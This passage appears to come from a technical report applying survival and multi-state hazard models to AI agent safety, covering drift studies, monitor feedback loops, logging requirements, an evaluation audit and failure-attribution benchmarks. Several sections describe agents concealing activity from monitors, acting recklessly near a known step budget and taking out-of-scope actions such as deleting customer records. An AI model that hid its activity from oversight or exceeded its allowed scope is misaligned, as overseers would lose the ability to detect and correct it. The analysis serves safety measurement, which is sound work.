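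The two drift measures also overlap. A larger shift at the current round raises prompt-to-prompt drift and cumulative drift by the same amount, so its total effect is the product of their hazard ratios, as long as both use the same scale and the third measure doesn't change. For Gemini, that product is at most 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Taken literally, the regression implies that an abrupt shift slightly lowers Gemini's hazard of failure, which contradicts the claim that such shifts are the main cause of failure in all the models.

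The prompts come from eight fixed templates, so drift from one prompt to the next depends largely on which template follows which. The listed covariates include prompt length but not prompt type. The template in which the user pretends to agree and names a wrong answer may differ greatly in meaning from "Are you sure?", and it may also be more persuasive. Its persuasiveness would then appear in the regression as an effect of drift. Drift between prompts is an external covariate here because the experimenters wrote the templates in advance, but it would be internal in an ordinary conversation, where people change the subject partly because of the answers they get.

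A more basic problem is that Li and colleagues fit their preferred models, accelerated failure time models, with one summary of drift per conversation instead of a value for each round. These models describe how each covariate lengthens or shortens the time to the event. If the summary is total drift up to the first wrong answer, and every round after the first adds 0.4, a conversation that fails at round 2 has a total of 0.4, while one that lasts eight rounds has 2.8. Total drift would then predict duration perfectly without having any effect on it. Summaries over all eight rounds would avoid this but would use prompts sent after the failure. Such summaries may be possible with these data, because *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's original paper, scores recovery as well as early stability, so conversations presumably continue after a wrong answer.

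The reported accuracy gives further reason for doubt. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. At round 8, one of the accelerated models scores 0.000, and the Cox models score about 0.45. A perfect forecast from drift, topic and difficulty is hardly credible, and the Cox forecasts are worse than always forecasting 50%. Either the summaries reveal the outcome or the scoring is faulty. Drawing a survival curve from a Cox model with changing covariates also requires specifying how they change over time, and this step may have gone wrong.

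Two versions of the paper report these accuracy figures but explain them differently. The earlier version attributes the accelerated models' advantage to a risk that accelerates during the conversation, which it infers from tests showing that the effect of abrupt drift is not proportional. However, a Cox model allows the baseline hazard to take any shape, so it can also represent an accelerating risk. And the Weibull version of the accelerated model, which did best overall, has proportional hazards, so its advantage can't come from avoiding that assumption. The later version of the paper defines the drift measures and treats the Cox ratios mainly as descriptive averages. It also limits its claim about adaptation to "conversations that survive multiple shifts".

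The earlier version also appears to contradict itself. It describes its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, and reports a median survival of 4.2 rounds for that group against more than 7.8 for the low-risk group, which would mean that drift is harmful. But the medians differ slightly between statistical models, which could not happen if drift alone defined the groups. The groups were probably based on each model's predicted risk, so the figures are not evidence that drift is either harmful or protective.

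The later version also describes a monitor that flags most failing conversations several turns ahead, with a modest number of false alerts. At round 3, such a monitor can use only the drift up to round 3, so accuracy measured with whole-conversation summaries is little evidence of how well it would work. Researchers could test whether drift protects against failure by assigning the order of the prompts at random and comparing all conversations by their assigned order, including those that failed early. Adding a frailty term for each question would be an easier improvement, since all nine models face the same questions.

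### How agents and monitors change the hazards

Li and colleagues used a scripted user, but agents and the software around them react to one another. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* helps to separate several kinds of feedback.

A block may change what the agent does next. Suppose that after a first block, 70% of runs switch to an approved route and make no more out-of-scope attempts, while 30% keep trying, with a 0.20 chance of an attempt at each step. The average chance of an attempt is then 0.06 just after the block. If the filter stops every attempt and runs on the approved route complete at a rate of 0.20 per step, the average among runs still going rises to 0.11 five steps later. An analyst might conclude that blocks make agents gradually more likely to attempt out-of-scope actions, although no run has changed its behaviour since the block.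 Recording what kind of action followed the block would let the analyst model the two responses as separate states.

Blocks can also end observation. For example, three in a row return a run of Anthropic's coding agent to manual approval. If an analyst treats this handover as censoring, the censored runs will be those with the most trouble. Bouke requires censoring to come from a limit fixed by the design, not from a stop that depends on the run's history, so the handover should be treated as a separate ending.

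When an agent knows its step budget, its risk at each step depends on how many steps remain. Suppose an agent has a 0.01 chance of an out-of-scope effect at each step but becomes reckless in its last three steps, when the chance rises to 0.10, and suppose nothing else ends a run before the budget runs out. With a budget of ten steps, the risk is 32%. With a budget of 50, the risk within the first ten steps is only 9.6%, and the risk over all 50 is 55%. Extrapolating from the ten-step result at a constant rate would give 86% for 50 steps, even though that result is valid for a budget of ten. Bouke therefore recommends that evaluations state whether the agent knew its budget, so that readers can judge whether the result applies to a different budget.

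If a monitor can halt runs, an agent that conceals its activity from it raises the true risk. When each step has a 0.02 chance of an out-of-scope effect and a 0.08 chance of a halt, and runs end in no other way, 20% of runs eventually have an effect. This rises to 33% if the agent hides enough of its activity to halve the chance of a halt. If the monitor only keeps a log, concealment leaves the true risk unchanged but removes events from the record. An agent that hides half of its effects has an apparent hazard of about 0.01 instead of 0.02. A fall in recorded events after an agent learns about the monitor is therefore not evidence that it has become safer.

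The last kind of feedback occurs when the monitor halts runs and so changes the data used to retrain it. Suppose 1,000 runs exceed its risk threshold, and 40% of them would fail within five steps if allowed to continue. The monitor halts 900 at random and lets the other 100 continue, and 40 of those fail. If the developer retrains the monitor's model on these records and counts halted runs as runs that didn't fail, the risk above the threshold appears to be 4%. If runs below the threshold fail 5% of the time, the new model would rate the flagged runs as safer than the others.

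Treating the halts as censoring gives the right answer, 40%, but only because the monitor selected the runs to halt at random. If operators had let through the 100 runs they judged least dangerous, the estimate would be too low. If the monitor had halted all 1,000, the records would contain no information about what happens above the threshold. A warning also complicates the estimate, because the agent may act on it, as ProbGuard's household agent did, and a model fitted to runs without warnings can't predict that response.

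### From prediction to the effect of a change

Even if a trigger predicts failure well, a developer may not be able to use it to predict the effect of changing the filter. Suppose 5% of runs without a trigger fail and 20% of runs with one. If 10% of runs have a trigger, the overall failure rate is 6.5%. The developer then makes the filter stricter, and 30% of runs have a trigger. If those two failure rates stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to 9.5%. It would probably fall instead, because the stricter filter blocks some harmful actions that the old one allowed. Many of the new triggers also come from harmless actions in runs that were never in danger, so a trigger no longer indicates the same risk of failure.

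With the multi-state model, we can ask more precisely how many runs would fail if we changed the hazard of one transition and left the others alone. A quantity defined in this way is called an estimand, which is the exact quantity that an estimate is meant to approximate. We calculated one in an earlier table by halving the hazard of fault onset. That was legitimate because all the invented runs in the same state were alike, which is not true of runs in real data.

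Martinussen and colleagues show what can go wrong with an illness-death model in which an unmeasured frailty V multiplies both hazards out of the initial state. In terms of faults, a high V makes a normal run more likely to develop a fault and more likely to fail directly. V has an average of 1 and follows a gamma distribution, here the exponential distribution. Write A₀₁(t) and A₀₂(t) for the two baseline hazards λ₀₁ and λ₀₂ added up to time t. The hazard of direct failure that we would observe among runs still normal is

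λ₀₂(t) / [1 + A₀₁(t) + A₀₂(t)]

The denominator grows because the frailest runs leave the normal state first. If we prevented all faults, frail runs could leave only by failing directly, so the observed hazard would become

λ₀₂(t) / [1 + A₀₂(t)]

which is higher. An analyst who sets the hazard of faults to zero and keeps the observed hazard of direct failure would miss this increase. With both baseline hazards at 0.1 per unit of time, the analyst would predict that 42% of runs fail within 10 time units, whereas the correct figure is 50%. The fault had been removing frail runs from the normal state, so preventing it leaves more of them there to fail directly.

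The simple calculation requires that no unmeasured variable affects both the transition we want to change and any competing or later transition whose hazard we hold fixed. It would be correct if V affected only the onset of faults. For agents, task difficulty is likely to violate this condition because it affects faults, direct failures and failures after a fault. It would help to measure difficulty, for instance by running each task repeatedly, and include it in the model.

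Martinussen and colleagues use this condition to estimate what would happen if every subject entered the intermediate state at about a chosen time. In continuous time, hardly anyone enters at exactly the chosen moment, so they use a window around it. Their main example is patients waiting for a heart transplant. The equivalent for an agent would be a human review at around step 10 of every run. Researchers could estimate the outcome from ordinary records only if the records include the reasons some runs had an early review and others a late one or none.

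### Borrowing hazards from a randomised trial

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data*, assume that subjects have been assigned to treatment or control. For each transition, they choose the hazard observed in one of the two groups and calculate how many subjects would reach the final event. Changing the hazard for one transition gives a transition-targeted effect, changing the hazards for all transitions into a state gives an event-targeted effect, and changing those for all transitions along a route gives a path-targeted effect.

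Suppose a developer randomly assigns runs to an old or a new input filter. With the old filter, the chance of a fault is 0.10 per step, the chance of direct failure is 0.01, and the chance of failure after a fault is 0.20. The new filter halves the chance of a fault to 0.05, but the chance of failure after a fault is 0.30. The chance of direct failure is the same with both filters. The table gives the share of runs that fail by step 10 for each combination.

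| Hazard of fault onset from | Hazard of failure after a fault from | Failed by step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | Old filter | 0.461 |
| New filter | Old filter | 0.307 |
| Old filter | New filter | 0.539 |
| New filter | New filter | 0.355 |

The new filter reduces failures by 0.106 in total. The lower hazard of onset alone would reduce them by 0.154. The higher hazard after a fault adds 0.078 if the hazard of onset stays at the old filter's level, but only 0.048 once the new filter has made faults rarer. The effect of changing one transition's hazard therefore depends on the hazards of the other transitions. Deng and colleagues offer an average over the possible orders of the changes for analysts who want the separate effects to sum to the total.

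The method was applied to the LEADER trial, which randomly assigned 9,340 patients with type 2 diabetes to the drug liraglutide or a placebo. Before death, patients could have a major cardiovascular event, damage to small blood vessels, both in either order, or neither. Giving patients the treated group's hazard of a first major cardiovascular event reduced the calculated number of deaths, while changing only the hazards of death had no detectable effect. The drug therefore seems to save lives mainly by preventing those first events.

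Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start. The method also requires that censoring carry no information about the next transition, and that every history that can occur in one group be possible in the other. If the new filter halted every run at its second trigger, it would leave no runs with three triggers from which to estimate a hazard.

The individual parts still need careful interpretation, because each borrowed hazard is an average over the unmeasured characteristics of the runs that reached that state. Like the colon cancer drugs, the new filter may prevent only the milder cases, which would raise the later hazard without harming any run. Gorfine and colleagues call this collider bias. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of hazards from both groups describes a hypothetical process, not an intervention on a mechanism. The developer can therefore trust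 the total reduction of 0.106, but should not expect to achieve 0.154 by removing the part of the filter that looks harmful.

### When to run an experiment

A developer choosing between two filters should assign them to runs at random and compare the cumulative incidence of failure across all runs, measured from the first step. Comparing only runs with a trigger would undo the randomisation, because the filter affects which runs have one. The full comparison also includes the effects of the agent's response to the filter, at least for the agent tested. It doesn't show why one filter works better, just as the abort-option experiment didn't show why agents cheated less.

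To measure the effect of the block itself, an experimenter can wait until the filter triggers and then decide at random whether to block the action or let it through. Both groups have the same kinds of histories up to that moment, so on average neither task difficulty nor earlier blocks can explain a difference between them. This design is similar to fault injection, with the advantage that the agent produces the event itself and only the response is artificial. If later triggers in the same run are also randomized, the analyst has to account for the earlier decisions, since a first block may affect whether a second trigger occurs.

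Observational records are not enough to predict the effect of a proposed change if the monitor has always halted runs above its threshold, if task difficulty is unmeasured and affects several transitions, or if the change would give the agent something new to react to. Letting flagged actions through in a live system could cause the harm that blocking those actions is meant to prevent, so trials that do this should be run in a sandbox or at thresholds where the possible damage is small and reversible. An agent that can tell a sandbox from a live system may behave differently in the sandbox.

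## What has to be recorded, and what missed faults do to the estimates

To estimate the hazards, an analyst has to know which state each run was in at each step and why each run ended. Published records of AI agents rarely contain this information. Much of it can't be reconstructed later, so developers have to decide what to log before the first run. Even a careful log contains only the faults that a person or program noticed, and adding more runs doesn't correct the errors that missed faults cause in the estimates.

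### What a log needs

The example log below covers three invented runs of the database task, each limited to eight steps. Run 17 is the original run, in the version that ends with the agent deleting customer records.

| Run | Step | State before the step | What happened | Out-of-scope attempt | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | normal | nothing | no | – |
| 17 | 2 | normal | backup times out, fault begins | no | – |
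| 17 | 3–4 | faulted | nothing | no | – |
| 17 | 5 | faulted | filter blocks a command | yes | no |
| 17 | 6 | faulted | customer records deleted, failure | yes | yes |
| 18 | 1–8 | normal | step limit reached, censored | no | – |
| 19 | 1–3 | normal | nothing | no | – |
| 19 | 4 | normal | agent stops and asks the user | no | – |

These 18 steps are too few for a useful estimate, but they show how each number is calculated. The runs spent 14 steps in the normal state and one fault began, so the hazard of onset is 1/14. They spent four steps in the faulted state and one run failed, so the hazard of failure from that state is 1/4. The agents made two out-of-scope attempts in 18 steps, and one of them had an effect, so a is 2/18 and b is 1/2. One run stopped safely, so g is 1/18.

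The next table lists the main fields and what an analyst can do with each.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Unit of exposure, fixed in advance | Express every hazard per step, tool call or minute |
| Time of entry into each state | Form the risk sets and measure the time since a fault began |
| Blocked and successful attempts, kept apart | Estimate a and b separately |
| Safe stops, kept apart from failures | Estimate g |
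| Requests to stop that the software ignored | Distinguish an agent that never tried to stop from one that couldn't |
| Exhausted budget, marked as censoring | Estimate the cumulative incidence of failure |
| Whether the agent knew its budget | Judge whether the results apply to other budgets |
| Versions of the model, prompt, tools and filter | Compare hazards before and after a change |
| Task and batch | Allow for frailty and for runs that fail together |
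| Time of every check, including those that found nothing | Narrow down when a fault began |

Bouke's proposed minimum record has one row per attempt and includes most of these fields. It also includes whether the task could be completed within scope, what any monitor did, and where to find the raw log. Pan, Hong and Xie would link the record to the information the agent retrieved, changes to its memory, human interventions and later repairs. They also warn that evidence from one configuration may no longer hold after a change to the prompt, model or tools, so a log that mixes versions can hide an improvement or a decline.

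The unit matters because hazards in different units aren't comparable. A hazard of 0.01 per tool call is about 0.05 per turn if each turn has five calls. Censoring matters most at the end of the budget. In the earlier table of ten runs, the hazard at step 8 is 0.25, but it would be 1 if the analyst counted the three runs that exhausted their budgets as failures.

Bouke proposes a shorter list for incident reports. Each report should state whether the task was possible within scope, whether the agent had a way to stop and used it, what allowed the effect, and how many agents took part and over which channels. It should also give the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. The developer detected this 54 days later and disclosed it after another 44 days. An analyst who used the disclosure date as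 the event date would place the event 98 days too late.

### An audit of 102 evaluations

Bouke checked 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 against these requirements.

| What the evaluation does | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Records out-of-scope effects or broken specifications | 87 |
| Records safe stops as a separate outcome | 26 |
| Does both of these | 20 |
| Separates blocked from successful attempts | 11 fully, 12 in part |
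| Separates an exhausted budget from failure | 10 fully, 10 in part |
| Releases step-by-step records | 20 fully, 6 in part |

In 79 evaluations, the published results do not distinguish running out of budget from failure. Ninety evaluations don't state whether the agent knew its budget. The evaluations use 17 units of attempt, ranging from a tool call to a minute.

A hazard can be estimated only from the 26 evaluations with step-by-step records, and none of the 26 recorded everything the model needs. The hazard of an out-of-scope effect can be recovered from 11 of them, a and b from nine, and the hazard of a safe stop from three. In most of these cases, somebody would first have to relabel the transcripts. The study of routine office work comes closest to recording everything. It released 840 runs with fixed budgets and had separate categories for exhausted budgets and blocked attempts,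 but none for safe stops.

The exact counts are less certain than they look. To check them, a second coder coded a sample of 30 evaluations without seeing the first coder's answers. The table gives their agreement and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does it record an out-of-scope outcome? | 90% | 0.62 |
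| Does it record safe stops in any form? | 87% | 0.73 |
| Does it separate attempts or exhausted budgets, or release step records? | 73–77% | 0.31–0.47 |
| What is the unit of attempt? | 50% | 0.39 |

The figures of 79, 23 and 17 therefore come from the questions on which the coders agreed least. In a third pass, 50 evaluations were coded again, including all 26 with step records, and 108 of the 550 decisions differed from the first coder's. Only one coder assessed the other 52 evaluations. Bouke also coded a distinction as absent when a paper didn't mention it, so some of the 79 may have recorded exhausted budgets separately without reporting it.

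Depending on how the doubtful answers are resolved, the 79 could rise to as many as 90 and the 23 could fall to as few as 11. No evaluation meets all the requirements even on the most generous reading, so the main conclusion holds either way. The 102 evaluations came from one search, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field. Bouke wrote both the model and the audit questions and acknowledges that the questions favour what the model needs. An evaluation that only compares agents at one fixed budget does not need most of these fields.

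### Why transitions matter more than runs

When transitions are rare, the relative standard error of an estimated hazard is about 1/√d, where d is the number of transitions observed. It is 50% for four transitions and 10% for 100. An operator with complete logs of 10,000 runs, only four of which moved from faulted to failed, therefore has no more precise an estimate of that hazard, in relative terms, than an operator with four such failures in 100 runs.

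The table gives intervals for a hazard estimated from 1,000 steps in the starting state, with the count treated as Poisson.

| Transitions observed | Estimated hazard | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.0030 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00003 to 0.0056 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.0011 to 0.0102 |
| 25 | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.081 to 0.122 |

With four transitions, the top of the interval is nine times the bottom. If the four transitions had occurred over ten thousand steps, the estimated hazard would be one tenth as large, but that ratio would be the same.

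A transition that nobody has observed still has an upper limit. If the hazard is h, the chance of seeing no transition in n steps is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for h gives

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

which is the one-sided limit in the first row of the table. To show that a transition out of the faulted state has a hazard below 0.001, an operator would need about 3,000 faulted steps without one. If runs spend two steps in that state on average, this takes 1,500 runs, however many normal steps the log also contains. (SafetyDrift's learning curve levelled off much sooner, but only for predicting the next level.)

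These intervals also assume that transitions occur independently. Suppose 100 runs consist of ten runs on each of ten tasks, and the outcomes of runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the estimated failure rate is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as with independent runs, so the 100 runs give only as much information as about 27 independent ones. The interval has to be wider, as it does for overdispersed counts of disengagements.

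Bouke's estimator deals with this by resampling whole tasks or groups of agents, a procedure called the bootstrap. The analyst draws tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the hazard and repeats this many times. The method doesn't work for a transition that never occurred, because it would be missing from every new sample too and the interval would run from zero to zero.

### Missed faults and false alarms

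A run with a missed fault is recorded as normal. If the run then fails, the log shows a failure directly from the normal state. A false alarm causes a healthy run to be recorded as faulted.

In the three-state example, a normal run has a 0.10 chance per step of becoming faulted and a 0.01 chance of failing directly, and a faulted run has a 0.20 chance of failing. The table shows what an analyst would estimate over ten steps in two cases. In the first, the monitor never detects 40% of faults. In the second, it detects every fault, but at each step it also has a 0.05 chance of raising a false alarm on any normal run that doesn't already have an alarm, and the false alarm stays on that run's record.

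| Quantity | Perfect detection | 40% of faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard of fault onset | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.150 |
| Hazard of direct failure | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Hazard of failure after a fault | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.132 |
| Failed directly by step 10 | 0.063 | 0.222 | 0.052 |
| Failed after a fault by step 10 | 0.398 | 0.239 | 0.409 |

The total share of failures is 0.461 in every column. But when 40% of faults are missed, nearly half of the failures appear to occur without a fault, while the true share is 14%. A developer might conclude that better fault handling would do little good. A fault also seems to multiply the hazard of failure by about 6, when the true factor is 20. The apparent hazard of direct failure rises from 0.010 at step 1 to 0.051 at step 10 because runs with missed faults accumulate among those recorded as normal.

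If we know that the monitor catches 60% of faults, we can divide the 0.239 by 0.6 to recover the true 0.398, assuming that missed faults are as dangerous as detected ones. If the hazard of failure were instead 0.10 after a detected fault and 0.30 after a missed one, the correction would put direct failures at 0.150, still more than twice the true 0.063. Missed faults could plausibly be more dangerous in agents, given how much harm silent faults did in the earlier database experiment. An agent that conceals its activity causes the same bias, and probably hides the most important events.

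Designers of safety-critical hardware include the chance of detecting a fault, called coverage, in their models. *A new modeling approach to the safety evaluation* (Flammini, Marrone and colleagues, 2013) analyses railway control computers that compare their outputs before acting. It assumes that tests can detect 90% of permanent faults. Undetectable faults make up only 1% of all faults in the model but account for 7.6% of dangerous failures. The paper's maintenance model has separate states for detectable faults not yet found and faults that the tests can never find. This distinction is useful for agents too, because more frequent checks help only with detectable faults.

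To estimate a monitor's coverage, people can review a random sample of the runs it didn't flag. Suppose it flags 300 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers find a real fault in 240 of those 300. They then read 100 of the 700 unflagged runs and find a fault in 20, which suggests about 140 missed faults among the 700. The estimated coverage is 240/380, or 63%. Sampling error in the 100 runs alone gives an interval of about 54% to 73%, and the reviewers may have missed some faults themselves. Inserting faults deliberately takes less work, but it estimates coverage only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to insert.

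### Faults found only at checks

Some faults are found only when a program or a person checks for them, for example with a test suite that runs every five steps. If a check at step 5 is clean and one at step 10 finds a fault, the fault began between steps 6 and 10. This is called interval censoring. A run that fails at step 8 is harder to classify, because nobody knows whether it developed a fault after the clean check.

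The table applies perfect checks at different intervals to the three-state example.

| Check after every | Apparent direct failures by step 10 | Apparent failures after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.063 | 0.398 |
| 2 steps | 0.129 | 0.332 |
| 5 steps | 0.289 | 0.172 |
| 10 steps | 0.461 | 0 |

Checking every five steps distorts the split more than missing 40% of faults at random, because most runs that fail soon after a fault do so before the next check. The faults that the checks find appear more recent than they are. Those found at the step-5 check had begun an average of 1.8 steps earlier.

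Spreafico and colleagues measured the effect in simulated patients whose hazard of death was 11.2 times as high after a disease began. They compared checks every 3, 6 and 12 months. A standard Cox regression that used the date of diagnosis as the date of onset underestimated the effect of the disease, and the error grew with the interval between checks. They also asked how often the disease marker would rank a patient who dies at one year above one who survives. The correct figure was 71%, but the Cox estimate was 67% with checks every three months and 50%, no better than chance, with yearly checks. (Before the results of the first yearly check can count, no patient appears to have the disease.)

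The solution is to add the probabilities of every history that fits the record. Suppose a run is clean at step 5 and fails at step 7, before the next check. It may have stayed normal at step 6 and failed directly at step 7, which has probability 0.89 × 0.01 = 0.0089. Or it may have developed a fault at step 6 and then failed at step 7, which has probability 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The run contributes the sum, 0.0289, to the likelihood, and the chance that the failure was direct is 31%.

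Two R packages, *msm* and *SmoothHazard*, do this for the illness-death model. In the simulations, a *SmoothHazard* model with Weibull hazards had almost no bias, even with yearly checks, but the simulated hazards were also Weibull, which favored it. The package's more flexible model often failed to converge, especially in small samples, and the *msm* model used hazards with too few steps to follow the true curve. An operator with few failures would do better to check more often than to rely on a correction.

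### When nobody sees the true state

Some logs contain only a monitor's alarms, and nobody confirms whether there was a fault. A hidden-state model treats the true state as unknown and gives an alarm a different probability in each state. Suppose that at each step, the monitor raises an alarm in 60% of faulted runs and 5% of normal ones. After step 1 of the three-state example, 0.89 of all runs are normal and 0.10 are faulted. If a run has an alarm at step 1, we multiply these shares by 0.05 and 0.60 to get 0.0445 and 0.060. The probability of a fault is the second number divided by their sum, or 57%. If the run is still going after step 2, the probability rises to 94% with another alarm and falls to 36% without one.

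This calculation assumes the hazards and alarm rates are known. To estimate them from the log, the software adds up the probabilities of all possible hidden histories for each run and searches for the values that make the observed alarms and failures most likely. More than one set of values may fit the log equally well. If 6% of runs have an alarm after a single check and the monitor gives no false alarms, the hazard of onset could be 0.10 with 60% detection or 0.20 with 30% detection.

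Repeated checks can separate these possibilities, because a monitor that detects faults well should raise the alarm at most steps after one begins. But this works only if misses at different steps are independent, and a monitor that can't recognise a certain kind of fault will miss it every time. Suppose a monitor misses 40% of faults at each check. If the misses are independent, only 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6% of faults that last for four checks escape all four. If the monitor misses the same faults every time, 40% escape, and a model that assumes independence would far overestimate the probability that runs without alarms are healthy.

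Without alarms, the analyst has only the times of failure. In the three-state example, the hazard of failure among runs still going rises from 0.010 at step 1 to 0.087 at step 10. A hidden faulted state explains this rise, but so would a task that gets harder with every step, and the two models can fit equally well. A sample of runs with verified states distinguishes between them. Alarm rates measured on inserted faults can also help if natural faults are as easy to detect as inserted ones.

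### Finding the step where it began

The remaining option is to read the transcripts afterwards and mark where each fault began. This is slow, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that the labels are often ambiguous, since the annotator may need considerable expertise to identify the decisive step. Language models could label the transcripts faster, but so far they do it poorly.

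In the preprint *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to name the step that caused the failure in runs from Who&When. The table shows how often each of the five strongest models named the exact step.

| Model | Short runs (9 steps on average) | Long runs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
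| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

The scores for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of only 28 runs. If so, Opus 4.8 led by one run, and the interval for its score is about 24% to 58%. The ranking means little, but clearly none of the models is reliable on long runs.

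Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small open models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompting methods. They conclude that the models' activations contain more information about the error than their answers do. But only the classifiers were trained on labelled runs, so some of the gain may come from learning where annotators usually place the error.

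Organising the evidence better helps to some extent. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, presents a method that first works out which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. The table compares this method with a plain prompt that contains the whole transcript. Both use the same model, GLM-5.2.

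| Runs | Plain prompt, exact step | DeFA, exact step | DeFA, within one step | DeFA, within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (184 runs) | 17.9% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |
| Who&When Pro (300 runs) | 69.7% | 80.3% | 89.3% | 95.3% |

The errors in Who&When arose naturally, whereas those in Who&When Pro were inserted deliberately. Inserted errors may stand out more, and their positions are known exactly, while the labels for natural errors depend on human judgement. The collections also differ in other ways, such as Who&When Pro accepting several answers for some runs. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt that a monitor that works on inserted faults will work as well on an agent's own mistakes.

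Both collections contain only failed runs, and the correct answer for each run is the earliest error whose correction would have saved it. An analyst who wants to estimate the hazard of fault onset also needs the faults in successful runs, including faults from which the agent recovered. The analyst also can't use a collection of failures to measure how often a model would report a fault in a run that had none.

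*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes safe runs. It has 596 runs, nearly all synthetic, with an average of 24 steps. It covers risks that an agent creates without any outside attack, such as sending a payment without confirming the recipient. The tested models date from early 2026 or before. The table gives the best F1 score for each task, which combines the share of real risks found with the share of reports that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

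| Task | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a complete run is unsafe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps, whatever the type of risk | 60.7 | 89.6 |
| Find the risky steps and name one of twelve types of risk | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| Decide whether an unfinished run is already unsafe | 64.4 | – |

The scores for finding risky steps are generous because an answer counts if it is within three steps of the right one. That window covers seven steps of a 24-step run, and risky runs have more than two risky steps on average, so even a random guess would often succeed. The benchmark also excludes any synthetic run on which the three annotators disagreed, so real logs are probably harder. The last row is the most relevant to a live monitor because, for that test, the researchers cut the unsafe runs off just after the first risky action, before any later consequences could reveal it.

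Errors of a few steps in dating a fault's onset can greatly change the estimated hazards. Suppose three runs fail 4, 5 and 6 steps after their faults began. The hazard of failure is then three failures in 15 faulted steps, or 0.20 per step. If a model places each onset three steps too late, the same failures fall within six faulted steps and the hazard appears to be 0.50. The nine lost steps are counted as normal, so the estimated hazard of fault onset is also too low. Annotators can reduce this problem by marking the earliest and latest steps at which each fault could have begun, so that the analyst can treat the onset as interval-censored.
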